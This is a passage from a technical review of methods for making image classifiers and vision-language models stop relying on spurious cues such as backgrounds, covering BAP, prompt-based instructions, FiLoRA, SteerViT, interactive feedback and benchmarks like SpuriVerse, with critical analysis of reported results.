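BAP starts with about 5,000 birds cut out of photographs. It pastes each one onto ten random scenes, drawn from 50 kinds, and averages CLIP's embeddings of the ten pictures to get the bird's "anchor". BAP then pastes the bird onto new scenes and trains the network to embed each new picture close to the anchor. Finally, it freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on Waterbirds.

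The justification is that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of a foreground part and a background part. Averaging over many scenes keeps the bird's part and makes the background part nearly the same for every bird. The remaining background variance is proportional to 1/K for K scenes, so averaging ten scenes leaves a tenth of the variance of one.

Zaazou and Thomas tested whether embeddings add up in this way by comparing the embedding of each combined picture with the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. Across 300,000 pictures, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. Networks with the same architecture (ViT-B/16) but trained without text scored between 0.66 and 0.75.

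These scores are hard to compare because they also depend on how close together a network places its pictures in general. If any two pictures had a cosine of 0.7, three unrelated ones would score 2 × 0.7 / √(2 + 2 × 0.7), or 0.76, without any addition. The evidence for phrases is better. In one version of CLIP, prompts for single words had an average cosine of 0.61 with each other. By the same calculation, unrelated prompts would score 0.68, but the measured score was 0.90.

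The main result is on Waterbirds-100%, where every training image follows the pattern. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The control was trained on the same combined pictures for the same time, but to classify them rather than match anchors.

| Preparation of the network | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 21.9 |
| Control | 71.4 | 76.8 |
| BAP | 91.8 | 92.7 |

Zaazou and Thomas say that, to their knowledge, this is the first result above 90% on this version of the dataset. GALS, which guided attention with phrases, reached 56.7%, though with a different network. But only the labelled Waterbirds training pictures lack exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. During preparation, BAP shows the network each bird on random scenes, which can put a waterbird in a rainforest or a landbird over the ocean. BAP makes these pictures the same way Waterbirds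 was made, from the same collections of birds and scenes, but excludes the birds in the validation and test sets.

Several of the paper's experiments suggest that varied backgrounds matter more on Waterbirds than the additive structure of the embeddings. Worst-group accuracy was still 87.1% with an anchor made from a single scene, and 90.2% when the researchers replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for each kind of bird. The control's accuracy also depended heavily on which version of CLIP it started from. With OpenAI's version, it reached 87.4%, only 4 points below BAP.

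The anchors seem to matter more outside Waterbirds. On ordinary photographs of two similar bird species, the version with random vectors scored 11.7% on the worst group, while the full method improved on the unprepared network by more than 10 points. Anchors taken from CLIP probably help because they preserve much of what the network already represents about birds.

With BAP, the user provides an outline of each bird and a collection of scenes, not a verbal instruction to ignore forests or water. Together these amount to "ignore everything outside the outline". Words are used only if the user classifies pictures with text embeddings afterwards, and worst-group accuracy was then much lower, at 72.1% for CLIP and 59.1% for SigLIP 2.

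The process might still start with one word, since GroundedSAM could outline the birds from the word "bird" and BAP doesn't need perfect outlines. With CLIP, BAP reached 89.9% when the outlines included some of the original background and 82.5% when they were just rectangles. With only 50 birds, each pasted onto at least 16 scenes, it came within 3% of the full result. Zaazou and Thomas suggest automatic outlining but used the dataset's existing outlines in their experiments.

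The correction also removes far more than a phrase like "ignore the trees" implies. CLIP's accuracy fell from 79% to 5% on pictures of rainforests, from 81% to 1% on oceans, and from 93% to zero on classrooms. Retraining can easily undo the correction. When the researchers retrained the whole network on Waterbirds after BAP, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply, so they recommend keeping the network fixed and training only a classifier on top.

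Like a mask, BAP requires the spurious feature to be outside the object. Zaazou and Thomas say BAP wouldn't work on CelebA, where the feature is part of the person. Joint estimation can be used on CelebA because it works on directions in the embedding, but someone has to label both features first.

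## Is it enough to put the instruction in the prompt?

The classifiers in the earlier sections don't accept text, so they need a helper model to connect a correction phrase to the feature it names. A large vision-language model does accept text, so a user can add "ignore the background" to the question. This requires no retraining, but it can have three results. The model may repeat the instruction in its reply and answer as before. It may give a different answer that still depends on the background. Or the background may stop affecting the answer, which is what the user wanted.

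An instruction can change a model's answer without changing how much the model relies on a feature. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) found that the model Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. The model also reported hydrants about seven times as often in street scenes without hydrants as in random pictures without them. Suppose such a model adds 2 points of evidence for a clearly visible hydrant and 1.5 points for a street, and answers "yes" when the total is above a cut-off.

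| Picture | Evidence | Answer with cut-off 1 | Answer with cut-off 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant in a street | 3.5 | yes | yes |
| Hydrant in a warehouse | 2 | yes | yes |
| Street without a hydrant | 1.5 | yes (wrong) | no |
| Warehouse without a hydrant | 0 | no | no |

If a warning in the prompt only makes the model more cautious, the cut-off rises from 1 to 1.8 and all four answers are right. But a street scene still adds 1.5 points to the score. A half-hidden hydrant worth 1 point scores 2.5 in a street and 1 in a warehouse, so the model finds it only in the street. A test can detect this bias only if it compares pictures with and without the misleading cue, and counts missed objects as well as false reports.

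### Telling a model to watch only the person

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested prompts on videos from the HAT Action Swap collection. Each video shows a person doing one action in front of a background from another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. The model chooses between five actions: the one the person is doing, the one that matches the background, and three unrelated ones. The table shows the percentage of videos for which GPT-4o mini gave each kind of answer. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the first two.

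| Prompt | Person's action | Background's action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 39.14 | 51.40 | 9.5 |
| Neutral question, each choice starting "a video of a human" | 33.93 | 46.65 | 19.4 |
| Look only at the person, ignore the background | 40.92 | 46.99 | 12.1 |
| Look only at the background, not the person | 35.82 | 52.95 | 11.2 |
| Best of 20 machine-written prompts | 46.70 | 41.55 | 11.8 |

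The handwritten instruction to ignore the background reduced background answers by 4.4 points, but correct answers rose by only 1.8. Most of the difference went to unrelated actions. (The main text of the paper gives this prompt a reduction of 4.75 points. According to the scores in its appendix, that figure belongs to the prompt with reworded choices, which also lowered correct answers by 5 points.)

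The opposite instruction, to look only at the background, also had little effect. A model that fully followed it would nearly always choose the background's action, but GPT-4o mini still chose the person's action in 36% of the videos, and its background answers rose by less than 2 points.

To test whether better wording would help, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the prompts. Over 20 rounds, it proposed a prompt, received the scores on a quarter of the videos, and revised the prompt. The best result on the other three quarters came from a prompt that began "Ignore where the video takes place". It cut background answers by 9.85 points, but GPT-4o mini still answered according to the background in four out of ten videos.

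The 20 scores also fall into two clusters. Ten prompts produced between 45.3% and 46.7% correct answers, and the other ten between 39.2% and 40.7%. All ten prompts in the higher cluster contain a form of "ignore" or "disregard", while eight of the ten in the lower cluster use phrases such as "without using" or "regardless of". These words can't be the whole explanation, because the other two prompts in the lower cluster and the handwritten instruction also contain "ignore". A prompt with "Ignore the environment" scored 46.2%, and one with "Ignore the surroundings" scored 40.4%. Zhou and colleagues report a single score per prompt, so part of the gap may come from differences between test runs. Either way, a user couldn't have predicted a prompt's cluster from its meaning.

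A larger model didn't solve the problem. With the neutral question, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 chose the action that matched the background in 48.8% of the videos, and the 78-billion-parameter version did so in 48.4%. Correct answers rose from 40.3% to 45.7%. Giving the model more frames of each video reduced background answers and increased correct ones, probably because movement is evidence about the person and not about the scene.

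Removing the background has a much larger effect than asking a model to ignore it. When Zhou and colleagues trained an ordinary video classifier only on cut-out people, its background errors fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, and its correct answers rose from 9.6% to 23.3%. (This classifier chose between 50 actions, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table.) But its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Scenery is often useful evidence about an action, so any model that really ignored it would lose that evidence.

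### Naming the misleading cue

"Background" is a vague word, and a model might respond better to a warning about the specific thing that misleads it. SpurLens finds such things automatically. For each kind of object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a feeder for "bird". For each of these cues, an object detector ranks the pictures by how clearly the cue appears. SpurLens then compares the model's answers on the top and bottom 50 or 100 pictures in each ranking, and keeps the cue with the largest difference.

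On MS-COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Part of this 20.4-point difference comes from selecting the largest of many noisy differences. When Hosseini and colleagues made the same kind of selection from random rankings, the difference was 10.6 points. The newest model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B from 2026, had a difference of 10.5 points on the same pictures.

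They then tried five prompting strategies on three models. Three of these strategies warn the model about misleading features:

- A general warning asks the model to describe all the objects and "be mindful of misleading background features", but not to ignore real objects.
- A longer version adds GPT-4's list of possible cues for that object.
- The third version names only the strongest cue and states that its presence or absence doesn't settle whether the object is there.

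The third version has an unfair advantage, because Hosseini and colleagues used the test pictures to identify the strongest cue. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers. The pictures with the object come from Hard ImageNet, and those without it come from a similar collection, Spurious ImageNet.

| Model and prompt | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
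|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, plain question | 98.1 | 91.9 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, general warning | 97.5 | 89.3 | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, list of cues | 96.5 | 85.9 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, strongest cue | 97.0 | 88.9 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2, plain question | 95.1 | 84.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2, general warning | 95.6 | 87.0 | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2, list of cues | 73.3 | 63.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
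| Llama-3.2, strongest cue | 95.2 | 85.6 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, plain question | 91.4 | 85.2 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, general warning | 99.2 | 91.2 | 24.6 | 5.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6, list of cues | 94.8 | 81.2 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6, strongest cue | 89.6 | 82.7 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

When the cue was in the picture, all three models reported more absent objects with the general warning than without it, and LLaVA's rate nearly doubled. The increase may be due to the length of the descriptions rather than the warning, because the same prompt also included a request to describe everything in the picture, and a longer description has more chances to mention something that isn't there.

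Warning Llama with the list of cues reduced its false reports from 11.0% to 4.8%, but the model also missed more than a quarter of the real objects, even with the cue present. The cue's presence improved recognition by 10.4 points before the warning and 10.1 points after it. As in the hydrant example, the warning worked like a higher cut-off, changing the answers but leaving the model's reliance on the cue about the same.

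Naming the strongest cue changed the difference in recognition from 6.2 to 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL, from 10.4 to 9.6 for Llama and from 6.2 to 6.9 for LLaVA. These figures support Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion that prompting doesn't remove the reliance on the cue. Still, Qwen2-VL made half as many false reports, although its recognition fell by 3 points when the cue was absent. A user who mainly wants to avoid false reports might accept that trade-off.

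The two remaining strategies don't mention misleading features. Taking the majority answer to three differently worded questions improved every model's results slightly. Asking the model to describe the picture before asking about the object reduced false reports, but for LLaVA it widened the difference in recognition from 6.2 to 17.3 points.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested these models on Waterbirds, with a prompt that defined "waterbird" by listing the species but didn't mention backgrounds. Qwen2-VL correctly classified 96.0% of landbirds on land but 64.0% of landbirds over water. Llama correctly classified only 39.0% of landbirds over water, and LLaVA recognised only 13.2% of waterbirds on land. The researchers warn that pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds are unlike anything these models normally process, so the background may not be the cause of some of the errors.

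On CelebA, by contrast, Qwen2-VL classified 96.6% of blond men correctly, while the ordinary classifier of Sagawa and colleagues scored 41.1% on the same group. Unlike that classifier, Qwen2-VL was not trained on CelebA's labels. A large model's misconceptions come from its own training data, so a list of a dataset's known spurious features may not include them.

### When familiar facts override the picture

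Sometimes the misleading feature is the identity of the object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by giving chickens a third leg, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, or adding or removing a row on a chessboard, and asked models to count the altered feature. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly. On the modified ones, which also included optical illusions and patterned grids, their average accuracy was 17.05%. In 75.7% of cases they gave the answer that would be right for the familiar version.

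The questions were neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?"), so the wording didn't suggest the wrong answer. Asking the models to check their answers again, or to rely only on details in the image, improved accuracy only slightly. Showing them examples of animals with an abnormal number of legs didn't help, and some responses expressed doubt about the examples. With more reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose to about 40% on a subset of the questions, then fell as the reasoning got longer.

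Changing the picture worked better than changing the prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or replaced it with something very different, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. They take this as evidence that the background prompts the familiar answer, but accuracy may also have risen because legs are easier to count when nothing is behind them. Vo and colleagues saw similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4, but the figures date from 2025 and may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. *CounterCount* (2026) tests the same conflict between the image and the familiar answer, using counts of parts such as ears and wheels.

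A large vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes these together with the text. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of image encoders, and it gave the correct number of legs 95.26% of the time. The encoders had therefore kept the information, so the errors probably arose because the language model failed to use it. An instruction could in principle fix that, since the language model receives the prompt.

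Other errors probably begin earlier, in the image encoder. Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's encoder to recognise the objects in Hard ImageNet. When the usual cues were missing, these classifiers got worse by about as much on average as the complete model. The sizes of the drops matched only loosely across kinds of object, with a correlation of 0.25, so the encoder is probably responsible for part of the problem. In most vision-language models, the encoder processes the picture before the text comes in, so a prompt can't change what the encoder has emphasised or left out.

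### Training a model to obey

If a model doesn't follow such instructions reliably, engineers can train it to. In 2025, Lamb, Davies and colleagues introduced Focus Instruction Tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions about which features of a text to use and which to ignore. For example, an instruction might tell the model to judge a review by the opinion it expresses and ignore its length. The researchers measured success by the model's answers, and the method doesn't control what happens inside the model.

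*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that take pictures, sound and text, and lets the instruction change the network's weights. It builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to adapt a large network with little memory and computation. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds an update that is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but an update of rank 8, the rank used in FiLoRA, needs only 65,536.

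FiLoRA has several such updates for each matrix, one for each type of evidence, such as semantic content, visual appearance, sound and background. A small network reads the instruction I and produces a gate between 0 and 1 for each group. The matrix the model then uses is

W' = W + Σ_k g_k(I) ΔW_k

where ΔW_k is the update for group k and g_k(I) is its gate. The gates depend only on the instruction, and every layer uses the same ones. "Ignore the poster's colours" should produce a low gate for appearance and a high one for semantic content.

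Nothing in the formula links a group to its name, so the model has to learn the link in training. In one dataset, the task is to name a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. Suppose a drama has the dark red poster of a horror film. The training label is "drama" when the instruction is to use the plot, and "horror" when it is to use the poster's appearance. The poster and summary are the same both times, so the model can only get both right by using the instruction. An optional term in the loss also rewards high gates for the groups that the instruction favours and low gates for those it excludes.

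Chung and colleagues got the misleading labels by prompting another large vision-language model to judge only by the restricted cues, the kind of prompting that worked poorly in the tests above. They acknowledge that such models follow these prompts imperfectly, and they also restrict the input. For the film posters, the misleading labels matched the true ones 68% of the time, so the instruction changes the correct training answer for about a third of the films.

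### How much do the gates change?

The main results measure reliance sensitivity, which is how much the log probability of the label changes in response to a small change in a gate. "Core" groups carry evidence that belongs to the task, and "spurious" groups carry the rest.

| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on core evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 | 2.59 |
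| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 1.14 |
| Ignore core evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

The instruction clearly shifts the balance in the intended direction, but a single gate has a modest effect. On the film data, opposite instructions moved a core gate by 0.42 on average. With a sensitivity of 0.184, that changes the log probability by roughly 0.08, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 54%.

Paraphrased and compound instructions also worked, though less well. An example of a compound instruction is to focus on the interactions between people while ignoring background cues.

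| Type of instruction | Average change in the gates | Core sensitivity | Spurious sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrased | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Compound | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Chung and colleagues call this consistent, and the order stays the same, but the ratio of core to spurious sensitivity falls from about 2.6 for templates to 2.1 for paraphrases and 1.8 for compound instructions. The network that reads the instructions has learned more than a list of fixed sentences, but it separates core from spurious evidence less sharply as the wording becomes freer.

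Neither measure shows how much the model relies on the poster's colours. They describe only how the gates move and how much the gates matter. The extra term in the loss directly rewards moving the gates, so we should expect some movement however the model uses the picture. The gates also don't control the original weights W. Suppose the unmodified model scores a film as plot + 2 × colour, and the appearance update adds another 1 × colour. Closing the appearance gate completely removes only the addition, so the model still has 2 × colour unless another group has learned to cancel it.

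In one test, Chung and colleagues removed spurious features from the input and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. FiLoRA's predictions were more stable than those of full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA and prompting alone, and its accuracy declined more gradually as they suppressed more of these features. This is better evidence than the gate measures, and closer to what a user wants to know, because the researchers changed the picture or sound and checked the model's answer.

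### A few gates for every request

A user can type any instruction into FiLoRA, but the instruction acts only through the gates, whose number is fixed before training. If all scenery belongs to one background group, "ignore the trees" and "ignore the water" both lower the same gate. A doctor who wants a model to ignore the hospital tag on an X-ray would have to lower the gate for background or appearance, which could also suppress useful evidence. The methods that compare a phrase with an embedding don't have this limit, because they work with any word CLIP has learned.

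The results depend heavily on how the updates are grouped. When Chung and colleagues grouped them by parts of the network instead of by type of evidence, the ratio of core to spurious sensitivity fell from 2.47 to 1.53. With random groups it was 1.08, so instructions barely separated the two. They call the best way to choose the groups an open question and suggest learning them automatically. They also chose datasets where the types of evidence are fairly easy to tell apart, so the results are weaker evidence about pictures where they are mixed.

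FiLoRA's image captions show how broad a single gate can be. With an instruction to focus on semantic content, the caption for one photograph described a bird standing by the ocean. With an instruction to avoid visual appearance, it mentioned only "an animal" near the water. In another caption, "a girl" became "a person". Colours and clothing disappeared as requested, but so did the kind of animal, which in a bird classifier would be the answer. Scores on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, hardly changed (112.4 and 113.1), so they wouldn't reveal the loss.

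A caption that leaves out colours is also weak evidence that the model didn't use them. The model may have recognised the bird by its grey feathers and orange beak without mentioning those colours. In captioning, an instruction to ignore colour may be as much a request not to mention it as a request not to use it.

### Feeding the words into the image encoder

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, address the problem that a prompt usually arrives after the image encoder has finished. Their system, SteerViT, uses an existing vision transformer called DINOv2 as its image encoder. It leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and inserts small new layers after every second existing layer. Each new layer compares every patch of the picture with every word of the prompt and gives the patch a weighted mix of information from the words:

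new patch values = old patch values + tanh(α) × information from the words

The number α starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so the system begins as an exact copy of the original encoder. Training then increases the influence of the text where it helps. The additions have 21 million parameters, compared with a billion or more in a large vision-language model.

To make the system use the text, Ruthardt and colleagues train it to mark the image patches that a phrase refers to. In a kitchen picture, "the fruit bowl" and "the kettle" refer to different patches, so the system can't succeed by always marking the most prominent object. The training data has 162,000 pictures and 2.28 million picture-phrase pairs.

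The main test measures whether a phrase can make an embedding reflect an inconspicuous object. The test images are photographs of six kinds of scene, each with one of five objects added by an image editor, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen. Given one kitchen with a fruit bowl, the system must find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 kitchen pictures, using only the similarity of their embeddings. Random choice would succeed 20% of the time.

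| System | Correct first result |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, no text | 43.7% |
| FLAIR, where text selects from finished image features | 81.3% |
| SteerViT, correct phrase | 96.0% |
| SteerViT, phrase for a random wrong object | 47.7% |

SteerViT encodes every picture in a search with the same phrase, so the text alone can't be used to tell which ones contain a fruit bowl. The improvement has to come from the pictures. With the wrong phrase, SteerViT performs about as well as DINOv2 without text, which confirms that the improvement depends on the choice of words. Adding CLIP's text embedding to its finished image embedding improved its result by only 0.02%. But FLAIR's result shows that text can still help a lot after the encoder has finished, if the system has learned to use it.

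The effect is smaller on unedited photographs. On GeneCIS, another text-conditioned retrieval test, SteerViT put a correct picture first 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2 and 18.7% for a system designed for the task. In a separate test, Ruthardt and colleagues joined four photographs into one picture and measured how well the encoder's attention matched the outline of the named object. The score rose from 14.3% to 50.2%.

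These tests steer the encoder towards something, but a correction often has to steer it away. A high score in the kitchen test means that the fruit bowl now affects the embedding more than the differences between kitchens do, but the embedding may still contain information about the kitchen that a classifier trained on it could use. The training phrases also all name the thing to find, so this training doesn't teach the system what "ignore" means, and "ignore the trees" might well direct it to the trees. For Waterbirds, the safer prompt would be "the bird".

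## How far does one correction carry?

A user who types "ignore the trees" after looking at a few landbirds usually wants the correction to apply more widely. It could extend to:

- other images with the same feature, such as every landbird in front of trees
- other datasets, such as photographs from a different region or camera
- the same feature under other words ("woodland") or in other classes (waterbirds as well as landbirds)
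- spurious features that nobody named, such as the colour of the light.

The table shows how far each kind of correction could extend in principle.

| Form of the correction | Other images | Other datasets | Other words or classes | Unnamed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on single images | through retraining | if the retraining generalises | if the retraining generalises | if the marks cover everything except the object |
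| Phrase that selects training images | yes, within one class | if the retraining generalises | similar words, but one phrase per class | no |
| Phrase for the object to look at | yes | if the retraining generalises | every class of that object | yes, outside the object |
| Direction deleted from embeddings | yes | yes, with the same network | similar words, every class | no |
| Instruction in the prompt | yes, if repeated | yes, if repeated | yes | with a general warning |

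The earlier methods provide evidence for only parts of this table. The misconceptions found with Clarify mostly reappeared in ImageNet-V2, but nobody tested the corrected classifier on it. FiLoRA still responded to paraphrased instructions, though less sharply than to its fixed templates. Concept-guided fine-tuning helped categories outside the correction about as much as those in it. The background-removal method in *Birds of a Feather* suppressed all kinds of scenery, including kinds a user would never think to list. With GALS, the same training images produced either a bird classifier or a landscape classifier depending on the words used, so a phrase that suits one task may not suit another.

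### Starting from a single image

Feedback on a single image affects how the model classifies other images only through retraining. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduces a feedback loop called CAIPI that works this way. The software picks an image that should be informative, classifies it, and shows the person the answer with an explanation. The explanation comes from LIME, which approximates the classifier near that image by a weighted sum of simple components, such as the objects in the picture.

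If the answer and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the answer is wrong, they supply the right label. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the components that shouldn't have counted. The software then makes several copies of the image for each marked component, changes that component in each copy, and keeps the label. With two marked components and three copies for each, one correction adds six training images.

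In a linear classifier, correcting one picture can affect how the model treats all the others. Suppose the score is w₁b + w₂f, where b describes the bird and f the forest, and training finds the smallest weights that give each landbird a score of at least 1. For a landbird in a forest, b = 1 and f = 1, so both weights are 0.5. If we add a copy with the forest replaced by water, so that f = −1, the smallest weights that work for both pictures are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Because the same weights apply to every picture, the classifier now ignores the forest in all of them.

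Deep networks rarely have one weight for "forest", so they usually need many more examples. The type of classifier affects how well corrections work, even in small tests. Teso and Kersting used the 5 × 5 images from *Right for the Right Reasons*, where two rules fit the labels equally well. Corrections had little effect on a linear classifier that could spread its weight over both rules, but clearly steered one whose training favoured using only a few features.

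Teso and Kersting also tested a version of Decoy MNIST with clothing instead of digits. The network's test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of every training image, and 85% with three or five copies. Simulated users who never made a mistake provided the corrections. They corrected every training image, so the results don't show that a few corrections are enough.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of feedback to a real dataset of 2,410 images of leaf discs from healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet plants. The images were hyperspectral, recording many wavelengths instead of the usual three colours. A network told the two groups apart with 99% accuracy, but saliency maps showed that it often identified infected samples by the nutrient gel around the leaf.

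A biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. This rule would fit in a short phrase, but the method needed a mask for each sample. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty on the masked regions, and accuracy fell slightly, to 95%. To test the correction, they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform average. When the average came from the backgrounds, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%; when it came from whole images, they scored 50% and 82%. The masks covered everything except the leaf, so the correction could also exclude background features that the biologist hadn't noticed.

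The same correction failed on ordinary colour versions of these images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never ignored the background completely. They attribute this to the leaf showing less evidence of disease in three colours than in the full range of wavelengths. A correction therefore works better when the network has stronger evidence to use instead.

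It is still unclear how many images a person must correct. Schramowski and colleagues call the number of interactions an open issue and note that collecting feedback on explanations can take a lot of time.

### What a phrase finds and what it misses

A phrase avoids most of this work, but which pictures it applies to depends on how well the helper model finds the feature. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 pictures of waterbirds, 400 of them with trees in the background. If CLIP's threshold for "trees" selects 360 pictures and 300 of them do contain trees, the phrase covers 75% of the pictures with trees and misses the other 100. Its precision is 83%, because 60 of the selected pictures have no trees.

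The effect on retraining depends on the method. One version of Clarify gives the selected and unselected pictures equal total weight, so each of the 360 selected pictures has a weight of 1/720 and each of the 1,640 unselected ones has a weight of 1/3,280. In ordinary training, every picture has a weight of 1/2,000. The table compares this threshold with a lower and a higher one.

| Threshold | Pictures selected | With trees | Coverage | Precision | Weight of each tree picture found | Weight of each tree picture missed |
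|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 380 | 95% | 63% | 1.7 × ordinary | 0.7 × ordinary |
| Middle | 360 | 300 | 75% | 83% | 2.8 × ordinary | 0.6 × ordinary |
| High | 160 | 152 | 38% | 95% | 6.3 × ordinary | 0.5 × ordinary |

The 100 missed pictures have less influence than they had before the correction. If Clarify instead minimises the larger of the two subsets' losses, the missed pictures have no direct influence while the selected subset has the higher loss. The classifier can still improve on them indirectly, because if it learns to recognise waterbirds in front of some trees, it may recognise them in front of others.

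The 60 wrong pictures do less harm here. They get a sixth of the extra weight, and most of them show waterbirds over water, which the classifier already gets right. A low threshold wastes more weight this way, and a high one concentrates the correction on a few pictures. At the middle threshold, tree pictures of both kinds have about 45% of the total weight, compared with 50% for a perfect selection and 20% in ordinary training, so moderate selection errors don't necessarily ruin the correction.

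This estimate assumes that the pictures CLIP misses resemble the ones it finds. They probably don't, because CLIP is more likely to miss trees that are bare, distant or out of focus. The corrected classifier could then do well on pictures with leafy forests and still fail on pictures with bare trees, and a test set that CLIP had sorted with the same phrase would hide the problem.

With a penalty on pixels, the 100 missed pictures add nothing to the penalty, so the model can still learn to use the trees in them. The 60 wrongly selected pictures can do more harm than in reweighting, because the mask may cover reeds, water or part of the bird. Random mistakes matter less if an engineer uses the selection to find a concept direction. Subtracting the average embedding of the unselected pictures from that of the selected ones gives a vector that points the same way as with perfect labels but is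 0.77 times as long. It changes direction only if the mistakes depend on something else, such as the kind of bird.

### Describing the classes instead of the mistake

Written descriptions of the classes might make a classifier rely less on shortcuts, including ones nobody has noticed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of this idea, neither of which tells the network what to ignore.

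Explicit guidance uses one written description per class. A frozen language model turns each description into an embedding. For each batch of N images, the software compares two tables of similarities, S_v for the image features and S_l for the descriptions of their classes, and adds a term to the usual loss:

L = L_classification + λ × (1/N²) × ‖S_v − S_l‖²

Two pictures of waterbirds have the same description, so their target similarity is 1 whether the birds appear over water or in a forest. This should make the model represent the two pictures similarly. Implicit guidance, which uses no descriptions, places a frozen part of a language model between the image network and the final classifier, on the theory that this part will reshape the features usefully.

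The table shows percent accuracy. In this version of CelebA, the task is to classify gender, and hair colour is the spurious feature.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| CelebA, overall | 61.3 | 72.1 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with a colour tint for each class | 16.5 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

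Both forms of guidance helped on every test, but the models still misclassified about four out of five waterbirds on land. Gowda and colleagues describe some of these gains as relative increases, which look large because the starting accuracy is so low. Guidance also helped somewhat on other datasets. For models trained on TinyImageNet, explicit guidance raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0%.

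The CelebA gain doesn't come mainly from the meaning of the descriptions. With descriptions assigned to the wrong classes, explicit guidance still reached 68.9%, keeping about 70% of the gain. With random weights in the language model, it reached 67.3%. CelebA has only two classes here, so the only number in the target table that depends on the text is the similarity between the two descriptions, and swapping them would leave it unchanged.

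Most of the improvement on CelebA probably comes from pulling together images of the same class, although Gowda and colleagues conclude from these tests that the semantic content drives the gains. Correct descriptions did score highest. But in a similar test of implicit guidance, scrambling the language model's weights still gave 70.9%, so about two thirds of that gain also remained.

### Testing on mistakes that nobody planted

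Because a list of known spurious features may miss the ones that mislead a large vision-language model, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes. (This is a different team from the one behind *Learning to Look*.) They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
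2. They prompted GPT-4o to propose spurious features that could explain each error, which left 1,717 candidates. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene for each question, one with the spurious feature and one without it. The right answer stayed the same.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. Three models answered the question for all the pictures. The researchers kept a question if at least one model scored at least 30 percentage points lower when the feature was present.

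This left 124 questions, each with its original image and ten generated images that contain the feature. In one example, someone holds an umbrella on a sunny day, and the model answers that it is raining.

The final check is weaker than it looks because each group has only ten pictures, so a difference of 30 points is only three pictures. A model that got 70% right regardless of the feature would show such a difference by chance about 11% of the time, and at least one of three such models would do so about 30% of the time. So some of the 124 questions may involve no real dependence on the named feature. The term "spurious" is also used broadly. In 37% of the questions, the model probably responded to the most prominent thing in the picture rather than what the question was about, such as a person jumping in the middle instead of someone sitting in the corner.

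Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. On the original images, the best two scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. Scores ranged from 23.4% to 51.5% on the generated pictures with the spurious feature, and from 64.0% to 85.5% on randomly drawn questions from the same benchmarks.

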